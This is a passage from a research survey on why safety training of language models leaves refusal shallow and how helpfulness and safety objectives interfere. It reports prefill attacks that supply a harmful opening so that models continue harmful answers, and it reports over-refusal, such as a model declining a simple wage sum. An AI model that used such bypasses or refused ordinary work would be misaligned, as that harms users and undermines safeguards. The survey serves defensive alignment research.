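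$$\Delta r_m = \eta\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_y(r_m, s)\big] + O(\eta^2)$$

The covariance is taken over the model's current answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. It is positive if answers with a higher combined score also tend to do better on objective *m*, in which case the objective improves. If the covariance is negative, the objective gets worse.

Suppose a model can either answer a harmful request or refuse it, with these rewards:

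| | Helpfulness | Safety | Combined, weight 0.5 on help | Combined, weight 0.6 on help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Refuse | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

With weight *w* on helpfulness, answering scores 0.9*w* and refusing scores 1 − 0.9*w*. Answering comes out ahead once *w* passes 1/1.8, or about 0.56. At a weight of 0.6, if the model gives both responses equally often, the covariance of safety with the combined score is

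$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0-1)\times(0.54-0.46) = -0.02$$

With η = 1, one step lowers the chance of refusal from 50% to about 48%. After fifty such steps, the model would answer about 98% of the time. This happens even though the safety reward is correct throughout, because the helpfulness reward outweighs it.

Helpfulness and safety can conflict on every harmful prompt and still both improve on average across the dataset. Suppose the dataset also includes a harmless question, such as how to kill weeds. Answering and refusing are both safe here, and they again score 0.9 and 0.1 for helpfulness. At a weight of 0.5, training lowers helpfulness on the harmful request but raises it by four times as much on the harmless one. If the two prompts are equally common, average helpfulness and average safety both improve.

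This form of the law treats the probabilities for each prompt as if they could change separately from those for other prompts. So it covers competition between rewards on the same prompt, but leaves out the spillover between prompts through shared weights, which is a more natural explanation of over-refusal.

The trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness depends on the answers being compared. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a request for a US senator's home address. Giving an address received reward scores of 9.63 for helpfulness and −30.25 for harmlessness, while refusing received −0.46 and 15.13. A weighted sum of these scores would favour giving an address only if helpfulness had more than about 82% of the weight.

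Another example from the same work is a request for help with a phishing website. A bare refusal scored −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. A refusal that also offered legitimate guidance scored 11.81 and 12.31, and would have the higher combined score at any helpfulness weight above about 27%. The conflict is much milder when the model can produce a response that is both safe and useful. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) builds on this idea with a reward based on both the safety and the helpfulness of the same output.

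### Nine ways of combining objectives

Lu and Jiang tested nine established algorithms for combining objectives, five that work on the rewards and four that work on the gradients. In the main experiments, they trained models to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than the noise level and more than 15% of its range, while another objective improved.

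The study tested ten algorithms, including its own, on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was always the objective that suffered. Interference depended heavily on the model, with 18 of the 19 cases coming from the two Qwen2.5 models and only one from Qwen3-1.7B. Among larger models, accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.51 in Ministral-8B but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 in Qwen3-8B.

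A control experiment supports the claim that combining the objectives caused most of the damage. Qwen2.5-1.5B finished with an accuracy of 0.535 when trained for accuracy alone, but 0.359 when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. Accuracy also fell further from its peak in the combined run, by 0.141 compared with 0.059.

Despite this interference, cosines between the objectives' gradients were mostly zero or above and moved towards zero as training went on. Such values are hard to interpret in large models, so they don't rule out conflict in parts of the network. But these results show that a developer who checks only for negative cosines could miss serious interference.

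The covariance law did not predict the main result either. Accuracy had a negative covariance with the combined score on fewer than 1% of the mathematics prompts, yet it fell well below its peak. Lu and Jiang attribute the mismatch to the fact that the law describes one small step, not where a long run ends up. The law did better on an instruction-following task, where helpfulness, measured as a word count capped at 150, had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts and fell by 0.04.

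Applying these results to refusal is an inference. Unlike a reward for refusing harmful requests, the brevity reward had a moving target. It went to any answer shorter than the running average of all earlier answers, so the target fell as answers shrank and the pressure to shorten them never stopped. In the combined run, answers ended at about 113 tokens, compared with 505 when the model trained for accuracy alone, which left much less room for working.

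Lu and Jiang also ran one experiment on safety data, but they scored the model with a classifier for toxic language. The score was 0.999 both before and after training. A polite answer to a dangerous request could pass such a test, so the experiment could not show whether refusal improved or got worse.

### Conflict in some parts of the model

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, measured refusal more directly. They studied attention heads, the units in each layer that draw information from other tokens. For each head, they compared the gradient from 500 harmful prompts with the gradient from 500 general-knowledge questions. They also switched off each head and measured the change in general accuracy and refusal. They gave a high conflict score to heads whose two gradients conflict and which matter more to general ability than to refusal.

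They then trained three chat models on 10,000 examples, half harmful and half benign, and varied which heads could change. The table gives average general ability, then the average success rate in resisting harmful requests, both as percentages. The last row gives results for Yu and colleagues' projection method.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
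| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| High-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Low-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |
| All, with projection | 59.7 / 89.8 | 74.1 / 77.0 | 38.6 / 58.9 |

Training the low-conflict quarter of heads preserved much more general ability than training the high-conflict quarter, and on Llama and Qwen it also produced slightly safer models. Cai and colleagues conclude that a small group of high-conflict heads causes most of the loss in ability.

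Their figures suggest that the damage was uneven but not confined to a few heads. When they trained each quarter of Llama's heads separately, from highest to lowest conflict, general ability fell by about 10, 9, 7 and 5 points. In Qwen the losses were 22, 24, 23 and 4 points. The losses also do not simply add up, since training a random quarter of Qwen's heads lowered its general ability by only 6 points.

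The head-level gradients may help explain why conflict is hard to see in a whole model. When the researchers ranked Llama's heads by gradient conflict alone, the average cosine was about −0.26 in the most conflicting quarter and +0.34 in the least conflicting, but only about +0.04 over all heads. A single average for the model could therefore suggest little conflict even when many heads were in conflict.

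However, gradient conflict alone did not reliably predict the general knowledge lost per point of safety gained. The correlation was −0.13 in Llama, 0.52 in Qwen and 0.67 in Mistral. For the full score, which also includes how much each head matters, the correlation was at least 0.94 in all three. Each correlation rests on only four groups of heads, but the pattern fits Yu and colleagues' view that conflict does harm only when other conditions are also present.

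Projection, which removes the conflict, gives better evidence that conflict is a cause. With all heads trainable, it recovered 23 points of general ability in Llama while losing less than one point of safety. In Qwen and Mistral it recovered 24 and 13 points but lost 12 and 14 points of safety, so in those models it partly traded safety for general ability.

Some of the lost ability was over-refusal. When asked how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes, a model with all its heads trained replied, "I apologize, but I cannot answer this question." In other cases it skipped the working and gave a wrong number. These wrong answers may have little to do with refusal, because the training answers could have changed how the model sets out a solution. Training a model only on the benign half of the data would help separate the two effects. The experiments also changed only the query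 matrices, one of several sets of weights in each head, so conflict elsewhere in the network could look different.

### Adding safety to a model that is already helpful

Continual learning is the study of how models acquire new skills without losing old ones. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* starts with models that can already follow instructions and trains them on 10,000 safety examples. The method computes gradients on small sets of helpfulness and truthfulness examples, then removes any part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same safety data mixed with 10,000 general examples.

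The table gives the safety score on StrongREJECT, where higher is safer, followed by instruction-following accuracy on IFEval, both in per cent.

| Training | Llama, SFT | Llama, DPO | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.6 / 67.3 | 56.6 / 67.3 | 44.8 / 64.3 | 44.8 / 64.3 |
| Safety data only | 97.3 / 57.1 | 97.7 / 41.2 | 90.5 / 57.3 | 63.6 / 63.2 |
| Safety and general data | 71.4 / 58.6 | 57.3 / 64.5 | 70.4 / 53.4 | 46.9 / 62.9 |
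| Safety data only, with projection | 94.8 / 60.3 | 85.9 / 63.8 | 87.4 / 63.0 | 72.6 / 63.4 |

Training on safety data alone made both models worse at following instructions, with the largest drop in Llama after DPO. Helpfulness and refusal can therefore interfere even when a developer trains them in separate stages.

The mixed-data row is closer to a test of joint training. Adding general examples weakened safety in all four comparisons, and under DPO it removed nearly all of the safety gain. But the general examples were much longer. In the one setting where the researchers compared input tokens, the mixture had 25.2 million and the safety data alone had 4.0 million. Safety examples were therefore a small part of the training data, and the loss of safety could come from dilution as well as from conflict between the two goals. More safety data, or a higher weight on it, might have restored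 the score.

In every column, projection did better than mixing on safety and reduced the loss in instruction following. In Qwen under DPO, it also improved safety compared with training on safety data alone, but in Llama under DPO, recovering instruction following lowered safety by almost 12 points. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also reports better trade-offs between goals when preference training takes gradient conflict into account. Both results suggest that some of the usual loss from training for both goals is avoidable.

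The order of training stages can also matter. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) taught models to decline questions beyond their knowledge and to refuse harmful requests. Teaching safety first produced high refusal rates on harmful requests but substantially reduced general ability and factual accuracy. Teaching safety second preserved ability and accuracy, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal. Training the goals in separate stages can therefore cause a different kind of interference. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also found that the gradients for safety and for a user's own task often conflict during later fine-tuning.

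### A computer-use agent with 81 refusals

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested joint training on an agent that operates a computer through its mouse and keyboard. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on demonstrations of 2,199 ordinary tasks, 460 tasks in which the agent avoided a hazard such as a fake website and still finished the job, and 81 refusals of requests that were harmful or had no safe solution.

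The mixtures being compared were trained for the same number of steps. Task success is measured on OSWorld, a set of ordinary computer tasks. Attack avoidance is measured on OS-BLIND, a safety test, and is 100% minus the attack success rate.

| Training demonstrations | Task success | Attack avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.8% | 5.0% |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.0% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and hazard avoidance | 53.2% | 13.0% |
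| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.5% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary tasks and a larger set of refusals | 43.2% | 66.7% |
| All three kinds | 49.7% | 66.3% |

The agent trained on all three kinds of demonstration succeeded at tasks about as often as the one trained on ordinary tasks alone, and it avoided far more attacks. Leaving the 81 refusals out of training lowered attack avoidance from 66.3% to 13.0%. Kang and colleagues suggest that the starting model already knew how to refuse and mainly needed examples of when to stop.

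When the researchers replaced the hazard-avoidance demonstrations in the safety data with more refusals, attack avoidance hardly changed but task success fell by 6.5 points. This looks like over-refusal, although the task score doesn't distinguish refusals from other failures. The hazard-avoidance demonstrations seem to have taught the agent that it doesn't always have to give up when it sees danger on the screen.

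The attack-avoidance figure has a similar weakness. An agent gets credit whether it refuses, finishes the task safely or fails to complete the harmful action. The result shows that a few refusals can greatly change behaviour without measurably hurting performance on ordinary tasks, but it gives little evidence of how robust that refusal is. When the researchers continued training the agent by RL on ordinary tasks alone, task success rose to 54.2% and attack avoidance fell by only two points, to 64.3%. This is mildly encouraging evidence that the behaviour lasts, at least for one small model and one kind of further training.

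### Does interference make refusal shallow?

Interference explains lost performance well. In Lu and Jiang's experiments, adding objectives lowered accuracy compared with training for accuracy alone, and in the two projection studies, removing conflicting parts of the gradient usually restored some general ability. Interference also plausibly explains over-refusal, through the spillover from harmful prompts to harmless ones. But both effects could occur even if refusal were not shallow.

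We have not yet found a study that varies the amount of interference and then measures token depth or the number of directions that control refusal. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety failures, discusses the performance loss from safety training and the shallowness of alignment under separate headings.

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* provides the nearest evidence, from a small test that attacked Qwen with an automated search for prompts that defeat refusal. The attack success rate was 54% after ordinary DPO on safety data and 24% after DPO with projection. For SFT, the rates were 32% and 26%. The DPO model with projection also refused more often on StrongREJECT, so its resistance could reflect more refusal overall. This explanation fits the SFT result less well, because projection slightly lowered that model's StrongREJECT score. However, projection lowered the SFT model's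 attack success rate by only six points, and the attack success rate does not show how far into an answer the safety training reached.

A more direct test would compute the helpfulness and safety gradients separately at each position in an answer. If interference makes refusal shallow, the two gradients should oppose each other more strongly at later positions than at the start. But if the training data contain no examples in which a model begins a harmful answer and then stops, there is no direct safety signal for the helpfulness gradient to oppose once a harmful answer has begun.

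## Why refusal training mostly changes the first words of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they called "shallow safety alignment". Their paper, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first appeared in 2024, and much of the later research on token depth builds on it.

### How much a refusal opening does

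Qi and colleagues compared a Llama 2 chat model and a Gemma chat model with their pretrained base models on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the Gemma chat model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

The researchers then started the base models' answers with openings like these and let the models continue. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers.

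| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

The base models had already learned from pretraining text how refusals usually continue. Safety training can therefore bring a model's rate of harmful answers close to the chat models' rates (0% for Llama and 2.1% for Gemma) just by making the model likely to open with a refusal.

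To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues collected harmful answers from another model. At each position *k* they measured

$$D_k = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<k})\big]$$

where *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the harmful answer before token *k*. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions for the next token were close to the base model's. With the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer already in place, the Llama chat model went on to produce harmful output 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens in place, it did so 57.0% of the time.

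As Qi and colleagues note, a large divergence doesn't show whether the change made the model safer. Training unrelated to safety can also cause one. *ShallowDefend* compares two models that use its assess-then-decide format, only one of them aligned for safety. Both differ from the base model at every position, because the format itself changes the whole answer. The difference between the two models is a better guide to the effect of safety training. It lies mostly in the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades.

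### Newer models

Shallow refusal persists in later models. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, measured a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones in Llama-3.1-8B. When they supplied the start of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 90.1% of the time against the chat version of that model and 96.1% against Qwen3-8B, compared with 23.0% against the older Llama 2 chat model.

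In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested longer harmful openings on a wider range of models. On AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, a 25-token harmful opening cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10%, including in gpt-oss, a family of open models from OpenAI. The refusal rate of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell more slowly, but was below 25% after 100 tokens. The test checked the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, so it could have missed answers that moved towards safe content without an explicit refusal.

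In some models that reason about safety before answering, training changes more than the first words. Sun and colleagues found that a model trained with their method diverged strongly from the starting model throughout the answer on safety data, but only slightly on general data. The small divergence on general data makes it less likely that the model had simply drifted everywhere. Because the method trains safety and reasoning together, the result also shows that training for two goals doesn't confine the change to the opening.

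Discussions of token depth usually assume a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in an answer over many denoising steps, and the tokens they produce first needn't be at the start of the text. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found refusals concentrated in the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. This suggests that shallow refusal may not require left-to-right writing. But the paper counted phrases such as "I'm sorry", which normally open an answer, so the result for positions is weaker evidence than the result for steps.

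According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap*, this kind of evidence shows that some training changes refusals more readily than it changes knowledge or reasoning, but only in selected models and settings, so the finding may not generalise.

### Teaching a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues describe an extreme case of shallow safety, in which a model never writes the first token of a harmful answer but would certainly complete the answer if that token were already there. The probability of the whole harmful answer is 0 × 1 = 0, so the model looks perfectly safe until something else supplies the first token.

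Their remedy was to train on what they called safety recovery examples. Each contains a harmful request, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. Half the time *k* was 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used 256 such examples along with ordinary requests, and minimised

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(y'\mid x')\big]$$

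Here *r* is the refusal, *h*<sub>≤*k*</sub> is the harmful opening, and *x*′ and *y*′ are an ordinary request and its answer. The weight α was 0.2. The loss counts only the tokens of the refusal, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening.

After this training, the Llama 2 chat model produced harmful output in 2.8% of cases when its answer began with 5 harmful tokens and 4.5% when it began with 40. It also diverged more from the base model at later positions. An automated search for prompts that defeat refusal still worked 19.0% of the time on AdvBench, down from 65.6%. General ability barely changed. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, fell from 51.8 to 49.5, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 25.5% to 25.2%.

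The second term of this loss trains the model on ordinary requests, so the researchers deepened refusal through a form of joint training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They trained the same Llama 2 chat model in three ways, changing only the text before the refusal and always giving half the weight to the same kind of ordinary data. They then placed a 50-token harmful passage either at the start of an answer or after part of a refusal, and tested whether the model continued it. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

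| Text before the refusal in training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage after part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| A harmful opening | 9.0 | 22.3 |
| Part of a refusal, then a harmful passage | 11.0 | 3.4 |

All three models were trained on helpfulness and refusal together, but their attack success rates ranged from 3.4% to 80.4%, so joint training can't explain why the first model was so much shallower than the others. The experiment didn't include a version without ordinary data, so it doesn't show whether that data weakened refusal in all three. Each model was already a finished chat model when this training began.

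The last column shows a problem with depth as a measure. A model can begin with a long refusal and still follow a harmful passage placed in the middle of it. Recovery examples at the start of answers help with such passages, but less than with harmful openings.

Training on examples that refuse after a harmful opening also becomes less effective as the opening gets longer. Zhang and colleagues found that a version of Gemma 2 trained this way refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests after 500 harmful tokens, compared with 0.4% for the unmodified model. They regard the method as an arms race that only pushes the point of failure deeper into the answer. But Qi and colleagues' examples had no more than 100 harmful tokens before the refusal. If the Gemma 2 version was trained with the same limit, what it learned partly carried over to much longer openings. The method also made Llama 2 refuse more harmless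 requests.

### Protecting the opening

Qi and colleagues' second remedy keeps refusal shallow but makes it harder to lose. It is a loss for later fine-tuning that limits how far the first few tokens can move from the original chat model:

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{chat}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

The model in training is π<sub>θ</sub>, the chat model it started from is π<sub>chat</sub>, and β<sub>*t*</sub> sets how strongly the loss limits change at each position. The loss multiplies the ordinary fine-tuning gradient at each token by 2σ(−β<sub>*t*</sub>*d*), where *d* is how much training has raised the token's log-probability. At the start, *d* is 0 and the factor is 1. Once a token has become about 7.4 times as likely, *d* is 2. The factor is then 0.04 if β<sub>*t*</sub> is 2, so learning at that token nearly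 stops, but 0.90 if β<sub>*t*</sub> is 0.1.

The researchers set β<sub>*t*</sub> to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. They then fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model to summarise conversations, a harmless task. With the ordinary loss, the success rate of attacks on the model rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. With the new loss it rose only to 3.2%, and the summaries scored almost as well, at 50.1 compared with 51.7. The gap was larger on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% with the new loss and 41.7% with the ordinary one.

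This supports the idea that much of the refusal behaviour in these models depends on the opening tokens, since keeping those tokens from changing preserved most of it. The loss doesn't make the model better at switching to a refusal once it has started a harmful answer, because it only preserves what the chat model already does.

### Young's argument

Young gives a mathematical reason why training might leave later tokens alone. The analysis considers a model that writes its own answers and minimises

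$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_{\mathrm{base}})$$

Harm(*y*) is a score from 0 to 1 for the finished answer, *P* is the model being trained, and λ sets how heavily harm is weighted relative to the KL penalty.

Let *h*<sub>*t*</sub> be the expected harm of an answer given its first *t* tokens, averaged over all the ways the model might finish it. Before the first token, *h*<sub>0</sub> is the model's overall rate of harm. After the last token, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> equals the actual harm of the answer. Each token moves *h*<sub>*t*</sub> up or down, but the expected change is always zero because *h*<sub>*t*</sub> already averages over every token that might come next. A sequence with this property is called a martingale.

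Young defines the harm information at a position as the average squared size of the move there:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_t - h_{t-1})^2\big]$$

Moves at different positions are uncorrelated, so these values add up to the total variance of harm. Each value measures how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer will be harmful the token at that position resolves.

The next step connects this estimate to training. The gradient of expected harm is a sum over positions:

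$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla\log P(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is over the choice of token at position *t*. It has the same form as Lu and Jiang's covariance law for objectives, but applies to positions within an answer. A position contributes to the gradient that changes token probabilities only if some possible tokens there lead to more expected harm than others, because otherwise the covariance is zero.

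Suppose the first *k* tokens always decide whether the answer is harmful. Young calls *k* the harm horizon. After the first *k* tokens, *h*<sub>*t*</sub> stays the same whatever the model writes, so later positions contribute nothing to the gradient. If later tokens do have a small effect on whether the answer is harmful, they can contribute a little, but the size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of its harm information.

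### A worked example

Take a model that complies with 30% of harmful requests and refuses the rest. Suppose its first token decides which it does, and every compliant answer has a harm score of 1. Expected harm starts at 0.3 and moves to either 1 or 0 after the first token, so

$$I_1 = 0.3\times(1-0.3)^2 + 0.7\times(0-0.3)^2 = 0.21$$

This is already the whole variance of harm, so every later position has zero harm information.

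Next, suppose that a fifth of the compliant answers turn back at token 50, before they have done any harm. The overall rate of harm is now 0.24. A compliant opening moves the estimate to 0.8, and a refusal moves it to 0. At token 50, the estimate for a compliant answer moves from 0.8 to either 1 or 0. The harm information is

$$I_1 = 0.3\times0.7\times0.8^2 \approx 0.134 \qquad I_{50} = 0.3\times0.8\times0.2 = 0.048$$

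Training now has a reason to act at token 50 as well, because turning back there leads to less harm than going on.

That signal depends on how often the model already turns back. If only one compliant answer in a thousand did so, harm information at token 50 would be about 0.0003, and the model would get almost no training signal to turn back more often. The signal also shrinks as the model gets better at refusing. If it complied with only 1% of harmful requests and a fifth of those answers still turned back, harm information at token 50 would be 0.0016, a thirtieth of its earlier value.

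### How far the argument goes

The zero-gradient result holds only if the opening determines the outcome, which is not quite true of real models. After 5 harmful tokens, Qi and colleagues' Llama chat model still avoided harmful output more than half the time, so later tokens can clearly change the outcome. The more important obstacle may be that the model rarely writes those 5 tokens itself, so training rarely reaches the point where recovering from them would help. Qi and colleagues gave the same explanation for RL, where a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom receives a penalty for what it would do after a harmful opening.

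The argument also applies most directly to RL, where the model learns from its own answers. In SFT, the loss counts every token of a refusal, even when the outcome is already clear. Most of Olmo 3 Think's improvement in safety came during SFT, so Young's theorem can't be the full explanation for that model.

A third complication is that a language model uses the same weights at every position, so training that changes the first token can accidentally change the fiftieth. In an appendix, Young proves that, past the harm horizon, such accidental changes are uncorrelated with harm. Young then predicts that a trained model will differ from its base model at late positions but will be no better at turning back from a harmful opening. This prediction is untested, and it doesn't follow directly from the proof. The proof covers answers that the model writes itself, not what happens after a harmful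 opening that the model would never have written.

Young also derives that, by the end of training, each position's divergence from the base model is at most roughly proportional to λ<sup>2</sup>*I*<sub>*t*</sub>. This bound holds only when λ is small, which means that the KL penalty dominates, and in practice the penalty is often very weak or absent. The zero-gradient result doesn't depend on λ being small.

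Young's objective contains no helpfulness reward, so the argument implies that training a model only to avoid harm can still produce shallow refusal. The gradient of the harm term vanishes past the horizon with or without the KL penalty, and the penalty only discourages changes at those later positions. The implication therefore holds even if the penalty is counted as a stand-in for helpfulness because it keeps the model close to its earlier abilities.

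Adding a helpfulness reward could still weaken refusal. In the earlier example with equal weights on helpfulness and safety, refusing a harmful request scored only 0.1 higher than answering it, compared with 1 higher under the safety reward alone. If switching to a refusal at token 50 scores the same as refusing at once, the signal to refuse falls to a tenth of its strength at both the first token and token 50. In this simple case, combining the rewards weakens the whole refusal without making it shallower.

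The result could be different if helpfulness changed gradually over a long answer. Each further paragraph of a harmful response might earn a little more reward for being useful, which would discourage the model from stopping late in the answer.

### A penalty for not turning back

Young proposes adding a penalty whenever the model fails to turn back from a harmful opening supplied by the trainer. Past the harm horizon, the best response to this penalty is a simple shift in the log-odds of turning back:

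$$p^* = \sigma\big(\operatorname{logit}(p_0) + \mu\gamma^{\,t-1}\big)$$

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the base model's chance of turning back at token *t*, logit is the logarithm of the odds, μ is the strength of the penalty, and γ, if below 1, weakens the penalty at later positions. With γ = 1 and a base chance of 0.1%, a penalty of 5 raises the chance to about 13%, and a penalty of 7 raises it to about 52%. Recovery examples can therefore work by putting the model in situations it would rarely reach by itself and making turning back worthwhile there.

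Changing the model's behaviour at more token positions requires more total divergence from the base model, which Young suggests may reduce fluency or knowledge. Qi and colleagues saw little loss of ability, but they used a small model and a fairly short range of positions. Young also acknowledges that stopping halfway through an answer can be worse than finishing it and adding context.

### Predictable refusals and weak gradients

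Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that also covers SFT. A language model tends to continue whatever kind of answer it has started, which they call autoregressive consistency. After "I cannot", the base model already assigns high probability to the rest of a refusal, so training has less to change there.

In SFT, the gradient on the score of the correct next token has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 1% and a later token 95%, the gradient sizes are 0.99 and 0.05. Lyu and colleagues prove that when all later tokens are nearly certain, both SFT and DPO mainly change the early ones.

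Real text is less predictable than the proof assumes. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off, for refusals and harmful answers alike. Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are already high for ordinary language. But a probability of 0.5 still leaves half of the maximum gradient, so the signal should weaken only partially.

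Stronger gradients on later words might not help anyway. In an ordinary SFT example, the end of a refusal always follows its beginning, so training harder on those later words would teach the model to finish refusals, not to stop partway through a harmful answer. DPO can train the model at positions inside harmful answers, because it includes them as the rejected half of each pair. Predictable continuations could weaken that useful signal.

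Bach and colleagues also argue that later tokens get weaker gradients, but they attribute this to position. They say early tokens influence everything that follows, while later tokens depend on longer stretches of text, which dilutes the signal. They call the result incomplete learning.

Qi and colleagues needed only 256 recovery examples to teach a model to refuse after as many as 100 harmful tokens. If late positions were hard to train in general, so few examples should have had little effect. Lyu and colleagues' account fits this result better. A refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very unexpected, so its first words produce a large gradient wherever they occur.

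Bach and colleagues identify undertrained positions by looking for base-favoured tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the chat model does. In harmful contexts, they counted about 45 of these at early positions and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. Most were punctuation, formatting or common words. I doubt that these counts measure incomplete learning. Probabilities must add up to one, so any training that makes some tokens more likely makes others less likely, and those become base-favoured. Base-favoured tokens were also most common at the start, where safety training supposedly had the most effect. The base model was Llama 3.1 and the chat model was Llama 3, so some of the differences may not come from safety training.

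Their intervention is more informative. At each step, they lowered the scores of tokens that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap. When answers began with 4 harmful tokens, this cut the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, while most general test scores changed by less than two points. The intervention exaggerates existing differences between the chat model and its base, so the large improvement suggests that those differences matter for safety. This counts somewhat against Young's prediction about late positions, although token 5 may still be early enough for ordinary safety training to have affected it.

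They also built the idea into training by penalising tokens favoured by the base model when they appeared in harmful answers. The success rate of attacks with a harmful opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 and from 85.9% to 44.3% in Qwen2.5-7B, with almost no change in general knowledge. So the method works to varying degrees, even if the explanation behind it is doubtful.

*DeShortcut-Align* (2026) puts more weight on the uniform wording of refusals, because a model can often predict a stock refusal from alarming words in the request, such as "exploit". Once this shortcut has made the loss small, little gradient remains to teach the model what the request means. This could explain over-refusal as well as a reliance on stock openings. But more varied refusals would still begin at the start of an answer, so the model might learn to judge requests better and still be unable to stop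 once it has begun a harmful answer.

These accounts give different reasons for the weak signal, but each would apply even to a model trained only on refusals, with no helpfulness reward.

### What the model can still detect

A model that has begun a harmful answer might fail to stop because it no longer detects the harm, or because it detects the harm but doesn't act on it. Researchers can investigate this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a particular property from a model's activations.

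Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *From Shallow to Deep*, found signs that information about whether a request is harmful fades once the model starts to comply. They trained a probe to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, using the Llama 2 chat model's activations at the end of 100 requests of each kind. The probe was more than 98% accurate there, but its accuracy fell to about chance when they forced the model to open with a compliant phrase. They concluded that the style of the answer had overwritten the model's representation of harmful intent.

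Another possible explanation is that the model kept the information in a different form that the probe could not read. The researchers trained the probe only at the end of the request and then applied it to later tokens.

Zhang and colleagues found that information about whether an answer is harmful is still available in the model's activations partway through the answer. They took the header, a short run of special tokens that normally marks the start of the model's turn, and inserted it again at positions up to 500 tokens into each answer. They then trained probes on the activations at these inserted tokens, using 30,000 conversations. The probes distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy in several model families. Probes on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse, which fits the fading that Zhou, Song and colleagues saw at such tokens.

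The probe's accuracy alone doesn't show that the model kept track of the harm while writing. By that point the model can read the harmful text, and the inserted header may prompt it to assess that text afresh. A trained probe can also pick up information that the model never uses.

But the inserted header also made many models refuse when Zhang and colleagues let them continue from it, with no change to their weights. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time after 500 harmful tokens. On AdvBench, Gemma 2's refusal rate rose from 0.4% to 90.8%, well above the 58.1% from recovery training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which repeatedly links refusal to the header because refusals begin there. On their account, inserting the header again can trigger the same response to the text the model has just written.

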